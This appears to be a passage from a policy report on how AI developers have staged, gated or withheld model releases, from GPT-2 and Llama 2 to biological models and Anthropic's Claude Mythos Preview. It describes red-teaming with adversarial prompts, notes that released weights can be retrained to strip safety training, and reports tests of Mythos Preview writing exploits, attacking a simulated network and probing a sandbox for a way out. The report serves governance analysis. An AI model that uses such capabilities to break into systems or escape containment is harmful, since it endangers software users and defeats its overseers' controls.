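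OpenAI's defenders thought the decision could be useful even if this model was not very dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to an article calling for full release, disputed the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself. Clark argued that researchers would one day need many examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create the first ones. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staged release had achieved little for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to reproduce, but might set a useful precedent.

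Other companies followed OpenAI's example for a while. Hugging Face, which built conversational AI and generally favoured openness, declined to release a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought the danger of fake news was overstated, but released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model out of respect for colleagues who had considered the question. NVIDIA trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model and published the code but not the weights, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Companies can enforce such decisions more easily than universities because managers can stop an employee from publishing, but managers can also use that power to suppress criticism of the company's products.

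The trial did little harm, partly because so little depended on the model. Researchers had to wait, some used time and computing power to duplicate the model, and OpenAI lost some goodwill. A long delay in releasing a more useful model would harm its potential users far more. Reproducing models also keeps getting cheaper. Willison (2024) reported in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model like the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20.

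OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A staff member told Shevlane that the staged release had shown CLIP could steer other models as they generated pictures, a use the company had not considered important. Staging can help developers learn about unexpected uses even if it does not prevent misuse.

OpenAI chose hosted access for GPT-3, the more powerful successor to GPT-2. In June 2020 it announced that customers would use the model through an API, the company's first commercial product. The largest GPT-3 model had taken more than 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, so others needed longer to reproduce it. Outside researchers could test the model without receiving the weights. An OpenAI employee described the API as dealing with "unfinished business from GPT-2". Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026,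 also ran on hosted systems.

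## Meta's Llama models and Microsoft's VibeVoice

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a new language model, to researchers it approved case by case. This was more open than OpenAI's API but less open than a public download. Within days anyone could get the weights. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to the public but held back one of its four sizes.

### The LLaMA leak

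The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters. Meta wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing infrastructure to study large models. It gave successful applicants the weights, so they could examine and retrain the model on their own machines.

In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies spread through torrents, which let users share large files directly with one another. CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The leaked LLaMA was exactly the model Meta had trained, unlike the students' reproduction of GPT-2, which was slightly weaker than the original.

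In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that Meta should have expected the leak, given its "seemingly minimal protections". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had chosen them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own computers. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message asking for money while posing as someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta called the incident a leak, but the senators noted that the company's chief AI scientist considered open models key to its commercial success. This suggests that Meta had little commercial reason to guard the file closely, though it does not suggest that Meta wanted the leak.

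The senators had little evidence of harm by June. The main questionable use of LLaMA they could cite was writing profiles and automating conversations on Tinder. They accepted that open models help research and competition, and that people had also misused ChatGPT, a hosted service, for phishing and malware. They mostly worried about what spammers and criminals might do later.

The leak also affected honest and dishonest users differently. Stanford researchers had built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, and they held back its weights while they consulted Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, remarked that malicious users would take the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules, and concluded that openness was better for everyone. But the same facts could justify keeping the weights on Meta's computers and giving researchers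 hosted access.

### Why a gate on weights is weak

A developer that gates its weights decides once whether to approve each applicant, then depends on that person's honesty and computer security for as long as the file matters. Each approval creates another place from which the weights can leak, and one leak is enough to defeat the restriction. If a developer approves 1,000 people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent. Stricter vetting lowers the risk per person, but a developer that wants many researchers to study its model has to keep approving people. During the H5N1 dispute, Philip Campbell of *Nature* had asked how anything sent to a university could stay confidential, and Meta had no good answer to the same problem.

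Hosted access fails less permanently. Someone who gets into a hosted model without permission, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, can use it only until the developer notices and blocks them. Someone could still steal the weights, but the developer has far fewer copies to protect and can choose how to protect them.

Updates do not solve the problem either. When programmers find a security flaw in ordinary open-source software, most users install the fix because the flaw endangers them. The essay *Llama We Doing This Again?* points out that a person who wants harmful output from a model has no reason to install a version that refuses to produce it. The old version also keeps working, and people may later find better ways to retrain it, so a model that was harmless at release could become more dangerous over the years. A developer testing a model before releasing its weights therefore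 has to consider both what it can already do and what others might turn it into.

### The missing size of Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter. After the leak, the company had put more effort into safety training and testing instead of tightening access. People still had to fill in a form, but Meta now allowed commercial use as well as research.

Meta released Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It also trained base and chat versions of a 34-billion-parameter model but released neither. In a footnote, Touvron and colleagues attributed the delay to "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Meta made this decision alone, and it did not name a test that the model had failed or give a release date.

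More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, red-teamed Llama 2 over several months. They tried to provoke harmful answers, and Meta used the resulting conversations to train safer versions. Meta measured progress by the number of successful prompts each tester found per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The testers also checked whether the models could help with nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues described the findings on weapons as marginal and said that Meta had dealt with them.

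They published automatic test results for all four sizes, including the one they withheld:

| Parameters | Exam score (plain) | Toxic text (plain) | Truthful answers (chat) | Toxic text (chat) | Released in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 45.3 | 21.25% | 57.04% | 0.00% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 54.8 | 26.10% | 62.18% | 0.00% | Yes |
| 34 billion | 62.6 | 21.19% | 67.20% | 0.02% | No |
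| 70 billion | 68.9 | 24.60% | 64.14% | 0.01% | Yes |

The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The truthfulness test uses questions that invite common misconceptions and counts the answers that are both true and informative. The toxicity test measures how often software classifies a model's text about minority groups as hateful.

These results do not explain why Meta withheld the 34-billion-parameter model. Its plain version produced the least toxic text of the four, and its chat version gave the most truthful answers. The difference between 0.02 per cent and zero is too small to matter. But a model could do well on both tests and still help a fraudster, so the tests are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse.

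The results from human judges were less favourable. Meta collected about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and three people judged each response. Touvron and colleagues noted that the 34-billion-parameter chat model gave unsafe answers about as often as Falcon, another developer's open-weight model. This was a weak result for the Llama 2 family, since they elsewhere ranked Falcon below the Llama 2 chat models overall. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, asked why this size "show[ed] worse safety to the point that they are delaying release". He noticed that most of the models did worse in multi-turn conversations.

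Lambert's reading and Meta's stated reason may both be correct. A poor result late in the project would have required more red-teaming, and Meta may not have had time for it before the launch. But Meta never said the model had done badly, and Touvron and colleagues warned that the ratings depended on the choice of prompts and subjective judgements.

Meta might also have withheld the 34-billion-parameter model because of its performance. It scored lower than the 13-billion-parameter model in mathematics, 24.2 against 28.7, but higher in the other seven groups of tests. Nearly a third of the computing time for training the family went into this model, so Meta had not treated it as a minor experiment.

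### Releasing a larger model and withholding a smaller one

Meta's stated criterion for withholding a model was whether it had tested the model enough. If the criterion had been dangerous abilities, Meta would presumably have withheld the largest model, since larger models are generally more capable. But Meta tuned the chat version of each size separately, and good results for one size do not guarantee good results for another, so a middle-sized model can be the last one ready.

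By this criterion, the decision to withhold the 34-billion-parameter model was reasonable, but it could not have reduced misuse much. The 70-billion-parameter model, which anyone could download on the same day, did better than the 34-billion model in all eight groups of tests. Even the largest of the first LLaMA models, which had been circulating since March, did better than it in seven.

The 34-billion-parameter model's main advantage over the 70-billion one was that it was cheaper to run. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, its weights take up 68 gigabytes and fit on one of the 80-gigabyte chips that Meta used for training. The larger model's weights take up 140 gigabytes and need two. Withholding the smaller model would have hindered malicious users who had one such chip and found the 13-billion model inadequate. It would also have hindered legitimate users in the same position,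 and there were probably far more of them.

Meta's reason also fits the chat version better than the plain one. The plain models had no safety training, and Touvron and colleagues told users to add it before deploying them, but Meta still released three of them. More red-teaming of the fourth seems unlikely to have revealed anything that mattered to a malicious user, who could retrain any of the other three.

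According to *Llama We Doing This Again?*, Meta's red team tested the chat models only by sending prompts, although anyone with the weights could also retrain them. A comment under the essay reported that versions of Llama 2 without the safety training were already easy to find. More time for red-teaming would have improved the model for people who used it as supplied, but would have protected much less against people who wanted to change it.

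### Code Llama

On 24 August 2023, 37 days after launching Llama 2, Meta released a family of programming models in three sizes, the largest with 34 billion parameters. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) explain in *Code Llama* that they made each model by further training the Llama 2 model of the same size. They therefore made the largest by training the model Meta had withheld on another 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly computer code. Meta offered the weights under the same licence as Llama 2 (*Introducing Code Llama, a state-of-the-art large language model for coding*, 2023).

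Code Llama was no substitute for the withheld chat model. Its instruction-following version gave truthful and informative answers to 47 per cent of the test questions, compared with 67 per cent for the chat model. But Code Llama was much better at programming. Its base version solved 48.8 per cent of a standard set of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 22.6 per cent for the base Llama 2 model. If Meta had been worried specifically about malicious code, Code Llama would have been the greater concern.

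Meta tested Code Llama before releasing it. Twenty-five employees took part in three red-teaming exercises, far fewer than for Llama 2, though the models had a narrower purpose. Some testers with malware experience doubted that the models posed much risk. One said that harmful programs were already easy to find on public websites and hacking forums, and that writing the code was not usually the obstacle for an expert. *PLOS ONE*'s committee had relied on a similar argument when it approved the horsepox paper. Another tester thought the models could still help people with little skill, which was also the main worry of that paper's critics.

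Meta did not repeat its explanation about red-teaming or announce that it had finished testing the original model, and apparently never released it. In December 2026, the *Llama 2-34B* entry in the research group Epoch AI's model database still listed the weights as closed. The delay has therefore lasted more than three years. The descendant has been public for nearly all of that time and was still on Meta's download page in June 2026. The original now has little practical value, since Epoch AI ranks it 227th of the 248 models whose capability it tracks.

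### Llama 4 Behemoth

Developers also keep models back for reasons unrelated to safety. While building Code Llama, Rozière and colleagues trained another 34-billion-parameter version on 15,000 automatically generated instructions. It solved 62.2 per cent of the programming problems, more than any model in the original August release. They used it for comparison and said in a single sentence that they were not releasing it. Nothing in the paper suggests that Meta considered it too powerful to release.

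It would have been easy to make the same mistake with Behemoth, the largest model in Meta's Llama 4 family, because leaving an enormous model out of a public release looks like a safety precaution. Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025 but not Behemoth. According to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025), Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters at a time and serves as a teacher for other models.

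Meta reportedly delayed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve the model, according to The Wall Street Journal, which cited people familiar with the project. RTÉ's summary of the report, *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*, says staff questioned whether the model improved enough on earlier versions to justify a public release. Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* adds that training problems had hurt its performance. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*, the planned launch moved from April to June and then to "fall or later".

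All these accounts depend on the Journal's unnamed sources. Nusca (2025) notes in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Meta therefore had no missed deadline to explain. The Journal's report is still much better evidence about Meta's motive than the model's absence is, since the absence fits almost any explanation.

Behemoth's role as a teacher model also complicates withholding. A developer can train a smaller model on a large model's output and release only the smaller one. The public does not get the weights, but it may get some of the large model's abilities. A developer that withholds a model because of a particular dangerous ability therefore needs to check whether the models it releases have learned that ability.

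### The withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft tried to withdraw part of VibeVoice, its family of speech models, after publishing it. On 25 August 2025 the company published a text-to-speech model that could produce conversations of up to 90 minutes with up to four speakers. On 5 September it announced on the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had therefore removed the text-to-speech code.

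The first version of the announcement, which survives in a copy of the page, made the removal sound more temporary. Microsoft (2025) said there that it had disabled the whole project page "until we are confident" about its use. The later version includes no such condition for restoring the code.

Microsoft did not describe the misuse, so outsiders cannot judge how serious it was. Microsoft warns on the project page that people could use realistic speech for impersonation, fraud and disinformation. OpenAI found no misuse of GPT-2 in nine months of monitoring, whereas Microsoft found misuse of VibeVoice within two weeks. Part of the difference may be that convincing fake speech is obviously useful for fraud.

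Users also reported that Microsoft had withdrawn a larger text-to-speech model. The announcement does not confirm this, because it mentions only code. The project page now lists one long-form text-to-speech model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and still links to its weights. The absence of a larger model is consistent with the users' reports but does not show when or why Microsoft removed it.

The page lists the online demonstration of the 1.5-billion-parameter model as "Disabled". Microsoft could turn off this hosted service for everyone, but not the copies of the code and weights that people had already downloaded. By 4 September, the day before the announcement, users had put a backup of the code online, and others uploaded copies of the model to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These copies remained available, and the people who maintained the backup later added a way to retrain the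 model for a new language or voice, which the withdrawn version lacked.

The removal may still have discouraged casual users who found no code on the official page and companies wary of relying on a copy of a model its developer had withdrawn. It would not have stopped someone who wanted the model for fraud and was willing to search for it.

Microsoft was more careful with its next speech generator. In December 2025 it openly released a text-to-speech model with 0.5 billion parameters but restricted its most easily misused feature, the choice of voice. It supplied the voices in a fixed format, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and users who wanted a different voice had to contact the company. People could still avoid the restriction by finding a copy of the August model.

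In January 2026 Microsoft openly released a speech-recognition model with 7 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the text-to-speech model whose code it had removed. The newer model turns speech into text, so nobody can use it on its own to imitate a voice.

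## Biological AI models: ESM3, Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3

A developer can also restrict a model before training it, by leaving some material out of the training data. The biology company EvolutionaryScale did this for its smallest ESM3 model and released that model's weights in June 2024, but kept the larger models behind an API. The Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, left many viruses out of the training data for Evo 2 and then released the whole model. Google DeepMind instead controlled access to AlphaFold 3, offering it only through a website at first and giving academics the weights six months later.

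### What the models predict and generate

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Cells build proteins from instructions in DNA. *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025) distinguishes between protein language models, which are trained on large collections of protein sequences, and genomic language models, which are trained on DNA.

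ESM3 is a protein language model. A user specifies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. Biohub's *ESM3* describes how the model's developers used it to design a new fluorescent protein. The protein glowed in the laboratory, although its sequence was only 58 per cent similar to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

Evo 2 is a genomic language model trained to predict the next letter in a stretch of DNA. It can evaluate existing DNA and generate new sequences. In tests on a gene associated with breast cancer, it separated harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones with over 90 per cent accuracy, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

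AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules chosen by the user, such as a protein and a piece of DNA, fit together in three dimensions. It does not design anything. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) stressed this on Google DeepMind's behalf in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, because biosecurity specialists worry more about models that design proteins.

### ESM3: a filtered model and its larger siblings

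ESM3 comes in three sizes, the largest with 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale offered all three through its API but released weights only for ESM3-open, a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

The company described its filter for ESM3-open as a precaution. Its scientists removed 10.6 million protein sequences that came from viruses or from organisms and toxins on the US select agent list, along with sequences that closely resembled them. These made up less than 1 per cent of the data. They also removed 14 per cent of the keywords users can give the model to describe a protein's function, because these were associated with viruses or toxins.

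To measure the effect, they trained another model of the same size without the filter and compared the two.

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations on other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Shapes of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The first two rows give the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements, and the third gives an accuracy score. A perfect result in each row is 1.

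Filtering ESM3-open's training data had the effect its designers wanted, with almost no loss of performance in the rest of biology. The model predicted the effects of viral mutations no better than a simple rule that contains no information about the protein family in question. The filter only slightly weakened a related ability, predicting the shapes of viral proteins.

The filter probably removed little marginal risk, since even without it, a model of this size was worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations than an older statistical method. The filter was more useful as a trial of a technique that might matter for stronger models. OpenAI likewise withheld GPT-2 partly to try out a practice that might matter for stronger models.

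Before releasing ESM3-open, the small model in the family, EvolutionaryScale gave outside scientists access to it and a report on its risk tests. The scientists all agreed that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. Their review concerned the small model, so it does not explain why the company withheld the weights of the larger ones.

The company had an obvious commercial reason to do so. In Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3*, the companies announced that the full family would be available through Amazon's cloud services, whose customers included nine of the ten largest drug companies. EvolutionaryScale also left a large collection of antibody sequences out of ESM3-open and listed this omission separately from its safety measures. Many drugs are antibodies, so the omission may also have protected the company's business.

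Hosting the larger models behind an API may also have been a precaution, since they could solve harder design problems. That decision is therefore consistent with either motive, but the virus filter is hard to explain except as a biosecurity measure.

### Evo 2: an open model without eukaryotic viruses

Arc and its partners, including NVIDIA, trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 128,000 genomes. In February 2025 they released the weights, code and training data, and kept no larger version for themselves. However, they had left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants.

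Arc said it excluded the material for safety reasons. Its first announcement described this material as "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", but Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, published a year later, mentions only viruses. It is safer to assume that the filter covered only viruses. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory advised the team on responsible development. She later helped write the proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels.

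Arc found that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling the DNA of human viruses and at making predictions about them. When testers tried to get it to generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". The testers used the model as Arc released it, but Bloomfield and colleagues report that further training partly restored the capability the exclusion had removed.

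The filter left the model useful for much other work. Researchers have applied Evo 2 to the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and of farm animals. Arc kept bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, in the training data. Its scientists tested 285 bacteriophages they had designed with the model, and 16 worked. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. A rule that excluded all viruses would have obstructed this research while adding little protection for people.

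Arc's motive is easier to identify than EvolutionaryScale's, because Arc accepted worse performance on some tasks and had no better version to sell to people who needed to do those tasks.

### AlphaFold 3: a server, then weights for academics

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug-discovery company, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without releasing the code or weights. Scientists could use a free server for non-commercial work, at first for only ten predictions a day. *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, an article in the biotechnology magazine GEN, reports that users had to choose small molecules from a fixed list and could not enter a drug of their own.

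More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest within the month, complaining mainly that nobody could check the results. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). The peer reviewers of Microsoft's protein-design study had also asked for withheld material, but its authors had withheld it for a security reason.

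Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, suggested that there might also be a security reason, saying that the journal considers "the potential implications for biosecurity" when it decides whether authors must publish code. But Google DeepMind had already concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release. Griffin and colleagues wrote on the day of the launch that it did not materially increase risk compared with other structure-prediction tools. The company had consulted more than 50 experts, in fields from virology to national security, while developing the AlphaFold models, and an internal safety council had reviewed its assessment.

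The opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, reports finding no statement in which DeepMind gave biosecurity as its reason for restricting access to AlphaFold 3. According to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the company instead said that the server balanced access for researchers against protecting its commercial interests.

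The restrictions support this explanation. A list that leaves out new drug molecules does little to stop someone studying a dangerous virus, but it prevents a rival from using the server to develop drugs. Only one restriction, the refusal of a small number of viral proteins, was clearly about biosecurity. Griffin and colleagues presented it as an experiment in screening requests to prepare for more powerful models.

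After the protest, the companies promised to release the model for academic use within six months. On 11 November 2024 they published the code for anyone to use non-commercially and began giving the weights to academics who applied. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes terms that limit the weights to universities, government bodies and other non-commercial organisations. These terms make sense as protection for a drug business but would be odd as a security measure, because they exclude established drug companies and admit any approved academic.

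LLaMA's weights had leaked within days under a similar arrangement. Two years after DeepMind began supplying the AlphaFold 3 weights, researchers still named it as the only source. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), for instance, provided its inputs and the model's predictions but referred readers to Google DeepMind for the weights.

### Independent versions of AlphaFold 3

By then, people who could not get the weights had good alternatives. *Nature* had published a detailed description of the method, and the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures biologists have worked out over 70 years, supplied much of the necessary data. As Carter and Butchello point out, anyone with a model's code and training data can build an equivalent if they have the skill and enough computing power.

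By November 2024, the company Chai Discovery offered a similar model, Chai-1, through a server with similar restrictions (BiopharmaTrend, *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source*). That month, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 after four months of development (MIT CSAIL, *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*). The team published the weights, code and training data and allowed commercial use (MIT Jameel Clinic, *Introducing Boltz-1*). *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) dates the Boltz-1 paper to 20 November, nine days after DeepMind's own release, and attributes the project to the dispute over AlphaFold 3.

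*Boltz-1*, a paper by an MIT team, compares AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better on average, probably because it handled DNA and RNA better. For proteins bound to each other or to small molecules, the differences were within the margin of error. AlphaFold 3's best prediction was physically plausible about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for Boltz-1, 27 per cent for Chai-1 and 97 per cent for Boltz-1x, a refined version of Boltz-1.

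AlphaFold 3 kept its lead longer on some specialised tasks. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, published in July 2026, found it generally better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how antibodies and T-cell receptors, which help the immune system recognise infections, attach to their targets. The MIT team released Boltz-2, which improved on Boltz-1, in June 2025, but *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* found it still slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3.

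Open models closed the remaining gap with AlphaFold 3 in 2026. Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* reports that Protenix-v1, an open model described in a February paper, matched AlphaFold 3 when both were trained on data up to the same date. By June another open model, ESMFold2, compared favourably with AlphaFold 3.

The length of the withholding period therefore depends on what counts as an equivalent model. A drug company that wanted a model about as good for most purposes waited a little over six months, roughly as long as the public waited for a substitute for the largest GPT-2 model, but one that needed AlphaFold 3's full accuracy on difficult targets waited closer to two years. DeepMind's restriction may have been commercially useful for that long, but it would have given defenders only about six months if the model had been dangerous.

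### Leaving out data or withholding the model

When a developer withholds a whole model, people without access can't use it for any research. Dunbrack complained that the AlphaFold 3 server was useless for research that needs thousands of predictions, and few of the researchers he had in mind were working on viruses. Nearly all of the loss from leaving out training data falls on one field. ESM3-open, which anyone could download, was almost as good as its unfiltered counterpart at predicting the effects of mutations on non-viral proteins.

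But the scientists this hinders include people who protect the public from viruses. The companies BioNTech and InstaDeep used an earlier ESM model to look for worrying variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the WHO designated them. A model with almost no information about viruses would be a poor basis for such work. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from an American engineering-biology consortium, argues that restrictions should be proportionate because these tools could contribute so much to vaccines and other research.

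The loss is limited. Griffin and colleagues list ways earlier AlphaFold models helped scientists study malaria, cholera and tuberculosis. A parasite causes malaria and bacteria cause the other two, so a filter like Evo 2's would not have removed these pathogens. Virologists can also still use models that other groups have built for them.

More fundamentally, filtering training data removes an ability for everyone, including vaccine laboratories, while a developer that vets its users can give those laboratories the ability and withhold it from strangers. In principle, a developer could do both by releasing a filtered model to the public and hosting an unfiltered one for approved virologists.

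Few academic laboratories are likely to restrict their models to vetted users. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees says that these committees reward open code and open weights, and that most would give little credit for a carefully managed release. A laboratory that filters its training data can still publish an open model and has no service to maintain, so filtering is attractive even where vetting users would serve virologists better.

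The filter's other weakness is that it applies to one model and does not restrict access to the data. Sequences of many human viruses are already public, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues propose to control only new data. Other developers may also judge the risk differently. The scientists who built *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying the diversity of viruses in nature, trained it on viral data and considered the danger low, noting that only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in their data infect humans.

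Arc cannot strengthen its filter in the copies of Evo 2 that people already have. By March 2026, users had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone. EvolutionaryScale kept the ability to restrict its larger ESM3 models, but others can quickly reproduce a hosted model when its method and data are public, as they did with AlphaFold 3.

Excluding data therefore protects best against people who use a model as supplied and lack the skill to change it. Redacting the H5N1 papers would have hindered a similar group. Excluding data may be enough for a model of modest ability, such as ESM3-open, because a more skilled person gains little from it. Relying on exclusion alone becomes harder to justify as models improve, and Arc says that future versions will need further safety work.

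### Release decisions in 2026

Biohub, a nonprofit founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, recruited the EvolutionaryScale team and has openly released its latest protein models, including ESMFold2, which can design proteins as well as predict their shapes. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that between 36 and 88 per cent of the small designed proteins attached to their intended disease targets in laboratory tests. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* says that the organisation's safety team assesses every model before release and adds protections "where necessary".

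Biohub's scientists had previously worked for EvolutionaryScale, which sold access to its best models. Their change of employer probably did more than any new finding about risk to make the newer models open. This also weakens the case that EvolutionaryScale kept its larger models hosted mainly for safety, though Biohub's models are different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Google DeepMind has become more selective about access to its models. It and Isomorphic Labs say in *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026) that they are giving trusted researchers access to their latest systems for work on vaccines and other defences. Isomorphic has not offered its drug-design engine for download, but it has set up a unit to use the engine on behalf of governments and nonprofit organisations during outbreaks. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that the company would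 not launch a model that reached a critical level of capability without adequate protections, and that none had reached that level (The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*). Commercial interests could therefore explain the limits on the drug-design engine, as they could for AlphaFold 3.

OpenAI has also begun to vet users of its life-science models. Its Rosalind Biodefense programme offers them to selected developers and government partners who work on biodefence and public health. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, warn that such programmes could favour rich institutions with good government connections. They want developers to name the tested capability that justifies each restriction, admit independent auditors, and state in advance what would end the restriction, such as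 an update to DNA screening. EvolutionaryScale and Arc published tests of what their filters removed, which partly meets the first condition. DeepMind met its deadline for releasing AlphaFold 3 to academics, but it had set that deadline in response to a protest about reproducibility, and the deadline did not depend on any defensive work.

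## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, and said it would not release it to the public. Its other Claude models stayed generally available. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Under an arrangement named Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software and limited them to security work. These partners used the model on hosted systems and did not receive its weights.

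### A decision outside the written policy

The main record of the decision to withhold the model is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and behaviour in more than 240 pages. Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills, which are as useful to attackers as to defenders. In a footnote, it added that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

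That policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under it, the company assessed whether Mythos Preview could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, help them make new ones, take harmful actions of its own, or speed up research enough to endanger international security. These assessments did not cover customers using the model to break into computers. The company judged the overall risk of catastrophe low, and thought the risk from new weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model.

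Anthropic therefore gave up sales that its policy did not forbid, which makes the safety reason somewhat more credible. But because the policy did not require the decision, outsiders have little to check it against. Anthropic published many test scores but did not say what score would make a model too dangerous to sell. NSABB's 2007 framework also lacked thresholds, but the editors who used it were not judging their own product.

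In May, Anthropic promised in *Project Glasswing* (2026) to make models of this class generally available once it had developed "far stronger safeguards". The document does not explain how Anthropic would measure their strength.

Anthropic made the decision itself and, in its account of the release process, named no individual or outside board as responsible. Outside groups, including government organisations, had tested the model for its ability to assist with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other dangers. The research organisations METR and Epoch AI had also tested it. Anthropic considered the results in its own assessment, much as OpenAI had used the findings of its four research partners in 2019.

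The company had never published a system card for a model it was keeping off general sale. It disclosed less about the flaws the model had found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes only a few of them, because more than 99 per cent still had no fix. For some of the others, it gives a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can practically recover the document from its hash, but anyone who later reads the document can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed.

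Anthropic promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Each redaction therefore had an end date, unlike the redaction of the type H papers. A matching hash proves only that Anthropic had written the description by a certain date, not that the flaw was serious.

### What the tests found

Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits for them. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview improved most on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 could already find flaws but almost never turned one into a working attack.

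| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs over which the model gained full control | 0 | 10 |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description, out of 1,507 | 67% | 83% |

The Firefox result looks less dramatic given the test conditions. Anthropic ran a formal version of the test without some of the browser's main defences. Almost every success depended on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when the testers removed those two flaws.

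An outside tester found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done so. The network had no active defences and little monitoring. The model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a correctly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment). The evidence of danger in April was therefore strongest for small organisations with weak security.

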